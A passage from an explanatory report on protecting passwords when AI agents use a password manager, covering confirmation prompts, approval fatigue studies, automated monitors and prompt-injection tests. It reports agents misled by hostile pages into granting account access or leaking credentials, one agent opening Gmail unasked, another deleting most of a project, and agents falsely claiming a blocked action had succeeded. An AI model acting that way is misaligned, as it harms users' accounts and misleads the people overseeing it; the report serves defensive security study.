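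The protection also depends on which window displays the action. According to W3C, the browser sends the authenticator only a hash of the request data, and the authenticator signs it without examining the contents. It therefore can't warn the user if the description on screen differs from the one behind the challenge. If a web page displayed the description, a hostile page could show "power.example" while the challenge was for the bank. Displaying it in the password manager's own window prevents this unless someone has compromised the computer.

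### Payments tied to an amount and a payee

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires banks and other payment providers to check at least two of three things when they authenticate a customer: something the customer knows, something they possess, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. This check generates an authentication code that the provider accepts only once.

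For remote electronic payments, the regulation adds "dynamic linking". The provider must tell the customer the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total amount and the named payees.

Suppose the user lets the agent pay the 80-euro electricity bill and approves the payment in the bank's app. The approval produces a code tied to that payee and amount, so if a hostile page then leads the agent to change the payee or raise the amount to 800 euros, the bank must reject the code. But if a forum post gave the agent a fraudster's account number before the payment began, the code would be tied to the fraudster's account. The user would have had to notice the wrong payee when the bank showed it.

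The regulation specifies the result but not the technical method. The European Banking Authority has confirmed that the bank may compute the code on its servers instead of on the customer's device. A password manager could apply the same principle by replacing the amount and payee with the item, the recipient and the kind of release. In some ways the need is greater for passwords, because a payment approval authorizes one transfer, while someone who has read a password can keep using it until the user changes it.

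The regulation also lets a bank skip the full check for a remote payment of up to 30 euros, provided that earlier payments since the last check total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five. The bank may also skip the check for payees on a list the customer has already approved. These exemptions keep small purchases convenient, but a misled agent could make several small payments before the bank checked that a person was present. Passwords have no obvious equivalent of a small payment, because a minor account may share its password with an important one.

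### Approval on a second device

An agent that controls a laptop's browser normally can't operate the user's phone. If the phone shows the request and collects the approval, a misled agent can't approve its own request. Both 1Password's Browserbase integration and 1Password for Agents show the request and collect the approval on the user's own device.

The user still has to know that the prompt on the phone is for the request on the laptop, and not for one that an attacker started elsewhere. One solution is a binding message, a short text or code that appears on both screens. The user approves the request only if the two match. With number matching, the user has to copy a number from one device to the other.

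For this type of authentication, NIST no longer accepts asking the user to compare values on two devices and press "approve", because people may approve without comparing them. Attackers exploit this by sending repeated requests until the user approves one to stop the interruptions. NIST instead requires the user to transfer a secret from one device to the other. Picking the right number from a short list isn't enough, because the user might guess it.

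The secret must have at least six digits, work only once and expire within 10 minutes. NIST also recommends limiting how many notifications a service sends before someone signs in.

If the laptop displays a number and the user types it into the phone, the agent may see the number but can't finish the approval, whereas a code that the user copies from the phone to the laptop passes through the browser that the agent controls. NIST considers neither method resistant to phishing, because a fake site can relay a manually entered code to the real one. WebAuthn's site binding prevents that relay.

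Number matching connects the phone to a session on the laptop, but the number doesn't show which action the user is approving. A user could copy "482107" correctly without knowing that the agent is waiting for the bank password. The phone therefore also needs to display the action and its recipient.

### Why a code in the agent's mailbox adds nothing

If a password manager emails the user a six-digit code before it reveals a password, an agent logged in to the user's mailbox can open the message and enter the code. The check then proves only that the requester can read the mailbox, which the agent could already do. This risk is realistic, since one commercial agent in Michael and Roesner's 2026 tests opened Gmail without asking for permission.

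NIST allows the two channels to end on the same device, but only if the device doesn't pass information from one to the other without the user's participation. An agent with both tabs open can pass that information itself, so the channels aren't independent. NIST prohibits email for this kind of authentication, although services may still use it to confirm an address or send an account-recovery code. An agent that can read those recovery codes may be able to get past a much stronger login.

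Text messages are a better second channel than email only if the phone doesn't copy them to a laptop where the agent can read them. NIST still permits codes sent over the telephone network, but treats them as a restricted method and requires services to offer an alternative.

One-time codes stored in the vault have a related weakness. 1Password for Claude can fill both the password and the code, so a single approval releases everything the website asks for. Both proofs then come from the same vault, and only the user's approval in 1Password's window requires a person.

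The European Commission's payment rules require that a breach of one proof not make the others unreliable. A provider that uses a phone or computer for several proofs must also limit the damage if someone compromises that device. The required measures include separate secure environments for the software and ways to detect tampering. Applied to agents, this means the user should give approval somewhere the agent cannot access, either in a protected part of the same computer or on another device.

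### Time limits and interrupted work

NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* sets out how often people should prove their identity again. It uses three levels of confidence that the right person controls the account.

| Level | Maximum time between full checks | Maximum time without activity | Explicit response to each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, basic confidence | 30 days | No required limit | Not required |
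| 2, high confidence | 24 hours | 1 hour | Recommended |
| 3, very high confidence | 12 hours | 15 minutes | Required |

The 12-hour limit is mandatory for services that follow the guidelines at level 3, and the other times are recommendations. At level 2, someone who has been inactive for too long can continue with just a password or fingerprint if the 24 hours haven't run out. NIST designed these limits for sessions in general, so they are far too long to be the only check before an agent reveals a password. The eight-hour unlock in the Comet case would have been well within the 24-hour limit.

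The inactivity limit is also less useful with an agent. NIST explains that periodic checks are meant to catch cases such as a user who walks away without logging out, and that activity resets the inactivity timer. A website may count the agent's clicks as the user's activity, so the timer might never run out while the agent works. The European payment rules set a shorter inactivity limit of five minutes, but an agent that keeps clicking could keep that from running out too. The limit on total time still works because clicks don't extend it.

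Single sign-on creates another gap. When a session at shop.example expires, the site may send the browser back to id.example, where the user is still signed in. id.example can then issue a new proof of identity without asking the user anything. NIST therefore makes shop.example responsible for deciding whether the user authenticated recently enough. If shop.example accepts any new proof without checking this, the agent can renew its own access.

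Shorter limits would close some of these gaps, but each check interrupts the user. NIST warns that constant requests for credentials encourage workarounds, such as storing the PIN or password meant to show that a person is present. A user tired of typing the vault password might give it to the agent, and the check would then no longer prove that a person is there. An agent that runs overnight would stop at the first request because nobody is there to answer it.

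1Password for Claude reduces interruptions by letting one approval cover more than one login. 1Password says the user can add other items to a request before approving it. ITPro's *1Password teams up with Anthropic to give Claude access to your credentials* reports that Claude can then work across several sites in one task without a credential prompt at each step. For a task involving six sites, the user might touch the fingerprint reader once instead of six times. One touch proves presence just as well, but the user is less likely to have considered each login when all six are on one screen.

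That compromise is reasonable for fills, since the agent never sees the passwords and the extension still checks each site. It is much harder to defend for reveals, because one careless touch would put six passwords into the agent's context. Reveals should also be rare, so requiring a fresh fingerprint for each one would be little trouble for most users. Exporting the vault or changing its password is rarer still and exposes every account, so the password manager should require a fresh check each time, preferably on a second device.

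## How well people judge approval requests

A fingerprint check can prove that the user approved a request, but approval protects passwords only if the user refuses the wrong requests. People approve wrong requests for several reasons. Habituation is a loss of attention from seeing similar prompts repeatedly. Someone who has approved two hundred harmless sign-ins may press the button without reading, even if the prompts arrive only twice a day. Approval fatigue comes from the effort of answering too many requests. Someone who faces forty in an hour may approve them to clear the screen, or turn the prompts off. An uninformative prompt leaves out something the user needs to know, so even a rested and attentive person may approve the wrong request.

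Sending fewer prompts reduces fatigue, but people can still approve a rare prompt out of habit if it always looks the same. Neither sending fewer prompts nor varying how they look helps if the prompt doesn't name the site. Writers on AI agents often treat fatigue and habituation as one problem. For example, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve as time goes on, which also covers habituation.

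### Browser warnings and phone permissions

Early research on phone permissions found that few people read them. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions while installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

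In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a dialog resembled a software license agreement, the more readily people accepted it, apparently out of a habit learned from other programs. People could therefore accept a new vault prompt out of habit the first time they see it, if it looks like other pop-ups.

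Browser warnings worked better in Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013), which used records of more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome had shown to real users. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's warnings about faulty encrypted connections, but 70.2% of Chrome's. Design probably explains part of that gap, although the two browsers also had different users.

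Malware warnings are rare and often block pages the user can do without, whereas an agent's approval request interrupts a task the user asked for, and the action is nearly always harmless. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie in earlier steps. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only the last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

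### How often users approve an agent's requests

Companies that make coding agents have the most data on approvals. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. It had earlier reported 93%.

Most of the requests behind these rates were probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges. OpenAI published a snapshot, which it calls illustrative, of 10,000 actions by its coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent can affect. A second model reviewed the other 720 and approved 713, or 99%. Since a reviewer that doesn't get tired approved 99% of requests, a person who approves 97% may not be careless. An approval rate measures how well people judge requests only if we also know which requests they should have refused.

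Even so, developers' accounts suggest inattention is common. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher.

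The interviews include separate examples of habituation and fatigue. One developer clicked through familiar prompts without looking at them closely. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent. People also vary their attention with the stakes, and 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. A request for a password might get the same extra care, at least while such requests remain unusual.

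### Incident reports about coding agents

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, looked at cases where approval had failed. They collected 290 public reports, mostly from the software site GitHub, of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports include 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused known damage.

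User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had not given enough information. These counts total 111, so at least six reports involved both problems. A prompt asking to run `python3 setup.py` is an example of one that gives too little information. It looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions, and rereading the prompt won't reveal them.

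The 80 cases of automatic approval are a different kind of failure, because nobody misjudged a prompt. Zhong and colleagues say that users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. One user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that it could remove duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project.

The reports don't measure how often approval works. People rarely file a report about a prompt they sensibly refused, and a dramatic loss attracts more attention than a small one. Besides users' decisions, the model's mistakes were a contributing cause in 168 reports and the software around the model in 218, with many reports counted under more than one cause.

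Vault prompts should avoid some of these problems. They appear less often, so users feel less pressure to switch them off, and "Fill your password on bank.example?" is much easier to understand than a line of shell commands. But users can still answer it out of habit.

### Tests with known unsafe requests

Researchers can measure people's judgment directly only by giving them requests they should refuse. Anthropic ran such a test with dangerous commands before it made automated review the default in Claude Code for most subscribers. According to the blog Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Hightower (2026) gives the same overall percentages.

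The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation and fatigue, but even 17% is very low, so the prompts were probably hard to read from the start. Anthropic had a commercial reason to compare the two methods, since the change lets its agent work longer without interruption. A high catch rate alone also doesn't show how many safe commands the classifier would block.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval prompt improves people's decisions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four kinds of prompt. Every participant judged 12 requests from a simulated agent that handled email, documents and purchases. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

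| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as the log version, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

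When requests showed more information, up to a log of earlier steps, unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% to 32.5%, but decisions took more than twice as long and people refused a few more legitimate requests. The benefit of arranging the facts around the consequence is less certain: after adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

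Participants could recognize some of the unsafe requests from the request alone, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. These most closely resemble a vault prompt that names bank.example when the agent is supposed to be fetching an electricity invoice. Even with the best version, participants approved 7 of 40 such requests. A prompt that clearly names the site will help users catch many mistakes, but it would be unwise to rely on them to catch every one.

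Half the requests participants saw were unsafe, and nothing real was at stake. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare. Their figures may therefore overstate how well people judge requests after seeing hundreds of harmless ones, although people might take more care when their own bank accounts are at risk.

### Decisions about personal data

The studies of commands and documents provide little evidence about whether people would give an agent a password. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools such as a bank or a travel service. They could allow or refuse the sharing, either once or permanently. In five questions, the researchers added data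 that the task didn't need.

Almost all participants (97.0%) allowed unnecessary data at least once, and 90% allowed it in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. This happened even though the researchers had first asked about privacy and put a warning on every question.

Participants had also selected the data they thought each task required. They shared unnecessary items about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the items were needed, and about 38% of the time when they correctly recognized them as unnecessary. Better information might prevent the first kind of mistake. The second is harder to explain, and suggests that some people agree to an assistant's requests unless they have a strong reason to refuse.

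People were more cautious with sensitive data. Participants withheld Social Security numbers in about 46% of the cases where the task needed them. They were almost evenly split on account credentials. The standard deviation of their choices, counted as yes or no, was 0.498, close to the maximum of about 0.5 for an even split.

These scenarios were imaginary and were about whether to share data, which is closer to a reveal than to a fill. The disagreement over credentials still means no single default will suit everyone, so a password manager has good reason to start with the safer one, which is to refuse reveals.

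### One malicious request in 5,000

Real attacks are likely to be much rarer than in any of these experiments. Suppose a user answers 20 prompts a day and one request in 5,000 is malicious, which works out to one malicious request every 250 days. Suppose the user is also very good at spotting attacks, refusing 95% of malicious requests and only 2% of legitimate ones. The table gives the average result over 250 days. All the figures are invented.

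| Kind of request | Number | Refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Legitimate | 4,999 | 99.98 | 4,899.02 |

The share of refusals that stop an attack is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 99.98} \approx 0.0094$$

or about 1%. For every attack this careful user stops, there are about 105 refusals that only delay legitimate work. The user may never find out which refusal was the useful one, since a blocked attack and a needless refusal can look the same afterwards. What the user does notice is that refusing causes trouble and approving almost never does. Habituation is a fairly reasonable response to that experience.

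At this level of skill, an attack would succeed about once in 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years. If the user approved 24.2% of malicious requests, as participants did with the best prompt in the Hossain study, one would succeed about every 1,030 days. At the 5% refusal rate that Hyrax reports for testers late in a session, one would succeed about every 263 days. These measured rates come from different tasks, so the results are illustrations and can't predict what would happen to a real vault. Even one approval could lose the user an email account and everything that depends on it.

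Removing harmless prompts considerably raises the share of refusals that stop an attack. Suppose the software handled enough legitimate requests on its own that the user saw only one prompt a day, while it still showed every malicious request. Over 250 days, the user would see 249 legitimate requests and one malicious one. With the same refusal rates, about 16% of refusals would stop an attack. SOPGuard's origin labels help in this way because they let it skip prompts for transfers that stay on one site.

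### Replacing some prompts with an undo

One way to reduce prompts is to let the agent act and have the user review the result. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, as often as without it, and interrupted the user less. On 11 other tasks, the researchers hid a destructive side effect, and the agents noticed and reversed it in eight. In the other three, the change looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject it at the end.

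This approach can't stop a mistake before it happens, which is acceptable when the system can undo the mistake, such as by restoring a deleted file. But nobody can take back a secret once an agent has read it, so YoloFS still asks before an agent opens sensitive files, such as the keys for logging in to remote computers. A password manager could likewise let an agent propose changes to an entry's title and show them to the user later, but it has to ask before revealing a password.

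### Rules that users write in advance

A written policy should also reduce the number of prompts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant took 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, and seven went beyond it, including reading bank transactions and buying a 25-dollar lounge pass.

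One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model approved some actions in advance and sent the rest to the user. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| | Approval of every action | Review by a model first | Rules written by the user |
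|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, the share of unrequested actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than among people who approved everything individually. It was also 14.5 points lower than in the group with a model, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

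The main reason was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they usually said yes when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Every request for private information in the experiment was for something the user hadn't asked the agent to do, so "never" would have blocked all of these requests without blocking anything users had asked for, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

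Participants' stated preferences were a weak guide to their later behavior. Before the simulated day, they had said what they would want in similar situations. In 56 cases, a participant with an "ask" rule had earlier answered "never" for the same kind of action, and in 24 of those cases the participant then approved it. Salerno and colleagues found that 61.7% of their survey respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Yan's result suggests that some of them might still approve a plausible request in the middle of a task.

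Yan can't say why people in the third group approved so much. They may have felt that the system was already protecting them because they had written rules. All three groups reported a strong sense of control. Approval rates may also differ partly because people with a "never" rule weren't asked about the actions it covered. That doesn't explain why a smaller share of actions was blocked overall, since that share includes automatic blocks. Yan added participants to the third group partway through, but the result was similar among those who had joined earlier.

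The unrequested actions in this study were mostly overeager help, and some were close to harmless. In every group, at least 84% of the people asked approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which is a much smaller mistake than giving away a password. Reading bank transactions is a better comparison for opening a password vault. Of the people who had to approve each action individually, 35% let the assistant read the transactions, as did 65% of those in the third group who were asked.

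In this experiment, "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the user's own task needed. This is less of a problem for a vault, because agents almost never need to do certain things there. A user who chooses "never" for exporting the vault or revealing its recovery key loses very little, and won't have to judge those requests correctly when busy.

### Letting software answer first

In Yan's second group, a model screened the requests first. It handled 8 of the 11 necessary actions by itself and sent all seven unrequested ones to the user. The participants then approved 46.1% of those seven. They saw 10 prompts instead of 18, but judged them no better than the people who saw all 18. However, they spent only about two minutes in total on these decisions, which may be too little for fatigue to build up.

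Coding agents increasingly let a model make the final decision as well. OpenAI says that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with automated review than with manual approval. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewing model approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of the denied cases, and the other three reached the user. Automated review removes nearly all the fatigue, but no user checks the approvals, so there is nobody to catch one that the model gets wrong.

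Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that doesn't call a language model. It records where each file came from and compares the result of an action with the user's restrictions. In 120 simulated attacks on one agent, blocking every action the monitor flagged or couldn't assess cut the harmful actions carried out from 52 to 6. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks with the monitor and 104 without it. When the researchers removed part of the monitor's records, the agent completed only 92, because the monitor blocked actions it couldn't assess.

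Automated screening also struggles when attacks are rare. The monitor raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless actions. At that rate, with 20 requests a day, it would raise roughly 200 false alarms for each malicious request in the invented example. If the software passes all of those to the user, the user faces the original problem on a smaller scale.

Software could also predict what the user would decide. The system by Wu and colleagues was right 85.1% of the time, but it would have granted 15.2% of the requests that users wanted to refuse, which is the more dangerous kind of mistake. The researchers tested it only on "always" and "never" answers, leaving out the cases where people wanted to be asked again, which are probably harder to predict.

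When the system answered only if it was very confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left about 74% of decisions to the user. Wu and colleagues also suggest excluding kinds of data on which people disagree strongly. People disagreed most about account credentials and employment details, which tied, so passwords should be among the first things to exclude.

Software can refuse requests to a password vault on the user's behalf much more safely than it can approve them, because a wrong refusal does far less harm than a wrong approval, as with origin matching. A screening model could block requests that don't fit the task and flag doubtful ones for closer attention, but the user would still have to approve each release.

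## What confirmation gates leave unprotected

Even if a password manager asks before every release and the user never approves a wrong one, an agent can expose a secret that was never in the vault, or misuse an account after a login the user was right to approve. Malicious software on the user's laptop can copy passwords without triggering a prompt. And if the agent works overnight, the user can't answer prompts while asleep.

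### Secrets outside the vault

A password manager can prompt the user only about the secrets it stores, so it shows no prompt when an agent reads a secret kept elsewhere. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists other secrets that agents come across, including one-time passwords in email and the tokens that keep a session open. According to the same survey, many agent frameworks guide developers to keep API keys in unencrypted environment variables, which are settings a program reads from the computer it runs on.

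Secrets stored in files can leak without an attacker. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a test in which a user asks an agent to review a project's environment and show everything that is configured. The agent displays the configuration files in the chat, including any passwords in them. In another test, the user wants a shared document that summarizes the configuration, and the agent has to read a file of credentials to write it. Copies can also remain in the agent's memory and in its unredacted log of tool calls, so the secret could leak from the same log that might help someone investigate a leak.

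GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports 28.65 million new secrets in code published on GitHub in 2025. About 28% of the incidents it covers began outside code, in workplace tools such as Slack and Jira. GitGuardian also found 33,185 different secrets in data from 6,943 machines compromised by a single malware campaign. The company sells tools for finding leaked secrets, and 59% of those machines were servers that build and test software, so the figures are a poor guide to a household laptop. But many people who have never used an API key keep a password in a notes file, and nearly everyone has a mailbox that receives password-reset links.

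Open sessions also bypass the vault. If the user in the invoice example is already signed in at bank.example, no vault prompt appears. Bitwarden's *Browser WebMCP and credential security for AI agents* warns that agents inherit more access through open sessions than anyone intended.

### Actions after an approved login

1Password generally treats filling in credentials as the security boundary of its autofill feature. The user approves one sign-in, but the website then gives the agent a session in which it can do whatever the user could. *Bounded Agents* (2026) identifies the same limit in the standards for delegating access. When a service issues a token, these standards establish whether a program may act for a user, but the safety of a later action may depend on what the agent has done since. For example, reading a customer list and sending an email may each be harmless alone but harmful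 when an agent does one after the other.

In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested two actions whose effects outlast the agent's session. One gives another program access to the user's account, and the other registers an address to which a service will send the account's billing events. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. Their tasks authorized neither that access nor that address, but a page they read contained hostile text. Without a defense, the unauthorized action went through in all 73 runs. When harmless text replaced the hostile text, the agents attempted it in none of 92 runs.

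The access page in this test was itself a confirmation gate. The page was meant for the account holder, but the service accepted the agent's click because it came from the account holder's session. Even when Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that only the user's task could authorize granting access, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded.

Hossen then put the check in the service. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of the exact actions the user's task authorizes, and it rejects anything else. The agents still sent the unauthorized request in all 70 attack runs, but the service rejected every one. It also completed the action in all 73 runs where the user's task named it. The list has to be specific, because when the task named one account and the page requested access to another, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved access to the account the page requested in 5 of 5 runs. GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch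 in all eight of its runs, so stronger models may make this mistake less often.

A real website would have to build two things that Hossen's test system provided: a way to detect that an agent controls the session, and a channel for receiving the list that no web page can write to. Users would also have to be more precise, because a request to "complete any pending setup tasks" authorizes no particular address, and the service would reject a legitimate one until the user restated the task. The hostile text was direct and easy to see, and a less direct version succeeded less often in smaller tests.

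Even after the service blocks an access, the agent can lead the user to approve it. In 49 of the 53 access runs that the service blocked, the agent's final answer recommended approving the access as a next step, and a user who trusts that answer might do so. In two other runs, the agent claimed that the access had gone through when it hadn't. The service should therefore report its decision directly to the user.

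Anthropic also sets limits in the agent. Its *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* says that Claude still asks before some sensitive actions after the user has approved a plan, and that it cannot make purchases or create accounts. But 1Password's launch post for the Claude integration says that Claude can complete a purchase. Although the two pages may describe different versions of the product, a user who reads only one could easily misunderstand what a sign-in lets Claude do.

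### The risks 1Password accepts

1Password lists four risks that its Claude integration does not remove. The last column shows who is responsible for each, which 1Password states for some risks and only implies for others.

| Accepted risk | What 1Password still does | Who is responsible for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker has administrator rights on the Mac, or runs software as the user | Blocks unauthorized programs from using the integration | Nobody by name; in practice, whoever looks after the Mac |
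| Someone has compromised the Claude app after pairing | Names the app in every prompt and waits for approval | Anthropic, for reporting its sessions accurately, and the user, for refusing bad requests |
| The website, or a script on it, misuses the submitted login | Fills only matching pages, submits at once, and clears the form after a failure | The website |
| The agent misuses the signed-in session | Protects the login until the website has it | Anthropic, through Claude's own safeguards |

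A website has to receive a password to check it, so no password manager can protect the user from a site that an attacker already controls. An origin check still passes because the site's address is correct. Using a different password on every site at least limits the loss to one account.

A compromised Mac is harder to contain because it holds the vault, the approval prompt and the browser's cookies. Moving the approval to a phone would stop malware from pressing "approve", but the malware could still copy the cookies of sites where the user is already signed in.

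1Password's protection ends when the login succeeds, and from then on the user depends on Anthropic to protect the signed-in session. The user may assume that 1Password protects the whole task, because the one prompt they see has 1Password's name on it.

### Agents that run when nobody can answer

Treating an unanswered request as a refusal is safe, but it defeats the purpose of a task scheduled overnight, so users and developers look for ways around the prompt. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that agents violate the assumptions behind OAuth and similar standards because agents often act long after the user has left. Developers then tend to let the agent reuse the user's token or to give it a permanent API key with far too much access.

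*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a compromise called standing delegation. The user grants a long-lived permission that does not itself allow any action on a website. At the start of each run, the software uses it to create a short-lived permission for that task. For a monthly electricity bill, the agent might have access to invoices only for ten minutes on the first of each month. The software can also check whether the rules have changed since the last run. A hostile page can still mislead the agent during those ten minutes, and the user may have granted the long-lived permission a year earlier.

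Unattended agents do leak credentials that they hold in readable form. In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) gave agents invented account details and asked them to sort an inbox. Nobody asked them to log in anywhere, but some inboxes contained a phishing message.

| Model | Disclosed account details after a phishing message | Submitted nothing after a genuine request |
|---|---|---|
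| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.1% | 44.3% |

The researchers count the last column as a drawback of caution. This is a little harsh, since a person who asked only for a sorted inbox may well prefer to handle the logins themselves. The drawback is clearer in another test, where the phishing message concerned a task that did need doing. The agents could have ignored the link and signed in at the genuine site, but the best agent did this without leaking anything only 27.7% of the time.

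A vault that checks a page's origin before filling in a login would have prevented many of these disclosures, even with no user present to confirm. The agents were worst at noticing pages that had the right host name but used an unencrypted connection. Claude Opus 4.8 disclosed details in 51.6% of those cases on average, against 4.7% when the page showed a certificate warning. An exact origin check includes the scheme, so it rejects an `http` page every time.

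### How coverage limits better prompts

A simple formula shows how much these gaps matter. Let $c$ be the share of routes to the user's accounts that the gate covers, and $e$ the share of malicious requests that the user approves. If attackers spread their attempts evenly over the routes, and every attempt on an uncovered route succeeds, the share of attempts that succeed is

$$S = (1 - c) + c \times e$$

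The first term counts attempts that never reach the gate, and the second counts those that reach it and get the user's approval. The values below are invented.

| Routes covered ($c$) | Malicious requests approved ($e$) | Succeed without a prompt | Succeed with approval | Total ($S$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
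| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.525 |

Better prompts cut the total success rate from 0.37 to 0.145, but the user never had a chance to refuse about 69% of the attempts that still succeed. Even a perfect user ($e = 0$) could not bring the total below 0.1 while a tenth of the routes remain uncovered.

The last row shows what could happen if attackers noticed the gate and shifted some attempts to routes it doesn't cover. Only half of their attempts now take a covered route, and more than half succeed, even though the user is as careful as before. The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because the model may refuse a hostile instruction on an uncovered route, or another defense may stop the attack.

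Adding prompts everywhere is a poor way to raise $c$, because approval fatigue may also raise $e$. If prompts on the last tenth of the routes tired the user into approving 30% of malicious requests again, the total would be 0.3, about twice what it was with those routes uncovered. Most of the extra coverage should therefore come from measures that don't prompt the user.

### Measures that work without the user's answer

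The table matches such measures to the gaps they address. Confirming an action again after login is a partial exception because it still needs a person, but it can catch a mistake that the login prompt would miss even if the user answered it correctly.

| Measure | What it protects against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent off the vault's website | Reading the whole vault through an open session | The user has to manage entries by hand |
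| Separate browser profile | Misuse of the user's open sessions | The user must sign in again for each account the agent needs |
| Small dedicated vault | A compromised app, or a careless approval | The user must maintain a second vault |
| Short-lived, narrow tokens | Misuse by an unattended agent, and later use of a stolen token | The website has to support them |
| Confirmation again before payments and new access grants | Harmful actions after login | More interruptions, and the task stops if nobody answers |
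| Logs that the agent cannot alter | Misuse that would otherwise go unnoticed | Someone has to read them, and they hold private information |
| Quick replacement of exposed secrets | Continued use of a leaked secret | Anything that relies on the old secret stops working |

*AI browsing now available for early testing in Brave* describes a browser agent that runs in a separate profile by default. That profile shares no cookies or logins with the user's own, so a forum post that sent the agent to bank.example would lead it only to a login page. The agent also can't open the browser's settings or unencrypted pages, or delete its session logs. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a separate profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts, but leaves the user to set one up. Many people probably won't do so, as with the opt-in fixes after the Comet report.

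A user can limit which passwords Claude can request by giving it a separate 1Password account, because 1Password lets people with several accounts choose which one to connect. If that account holds only the electricity and shopping logins, no prompt from Claude can release the bank password. The user has to keep the copied logins up to date, and malware on the Mac could still reach both accounts while they are unlocked.

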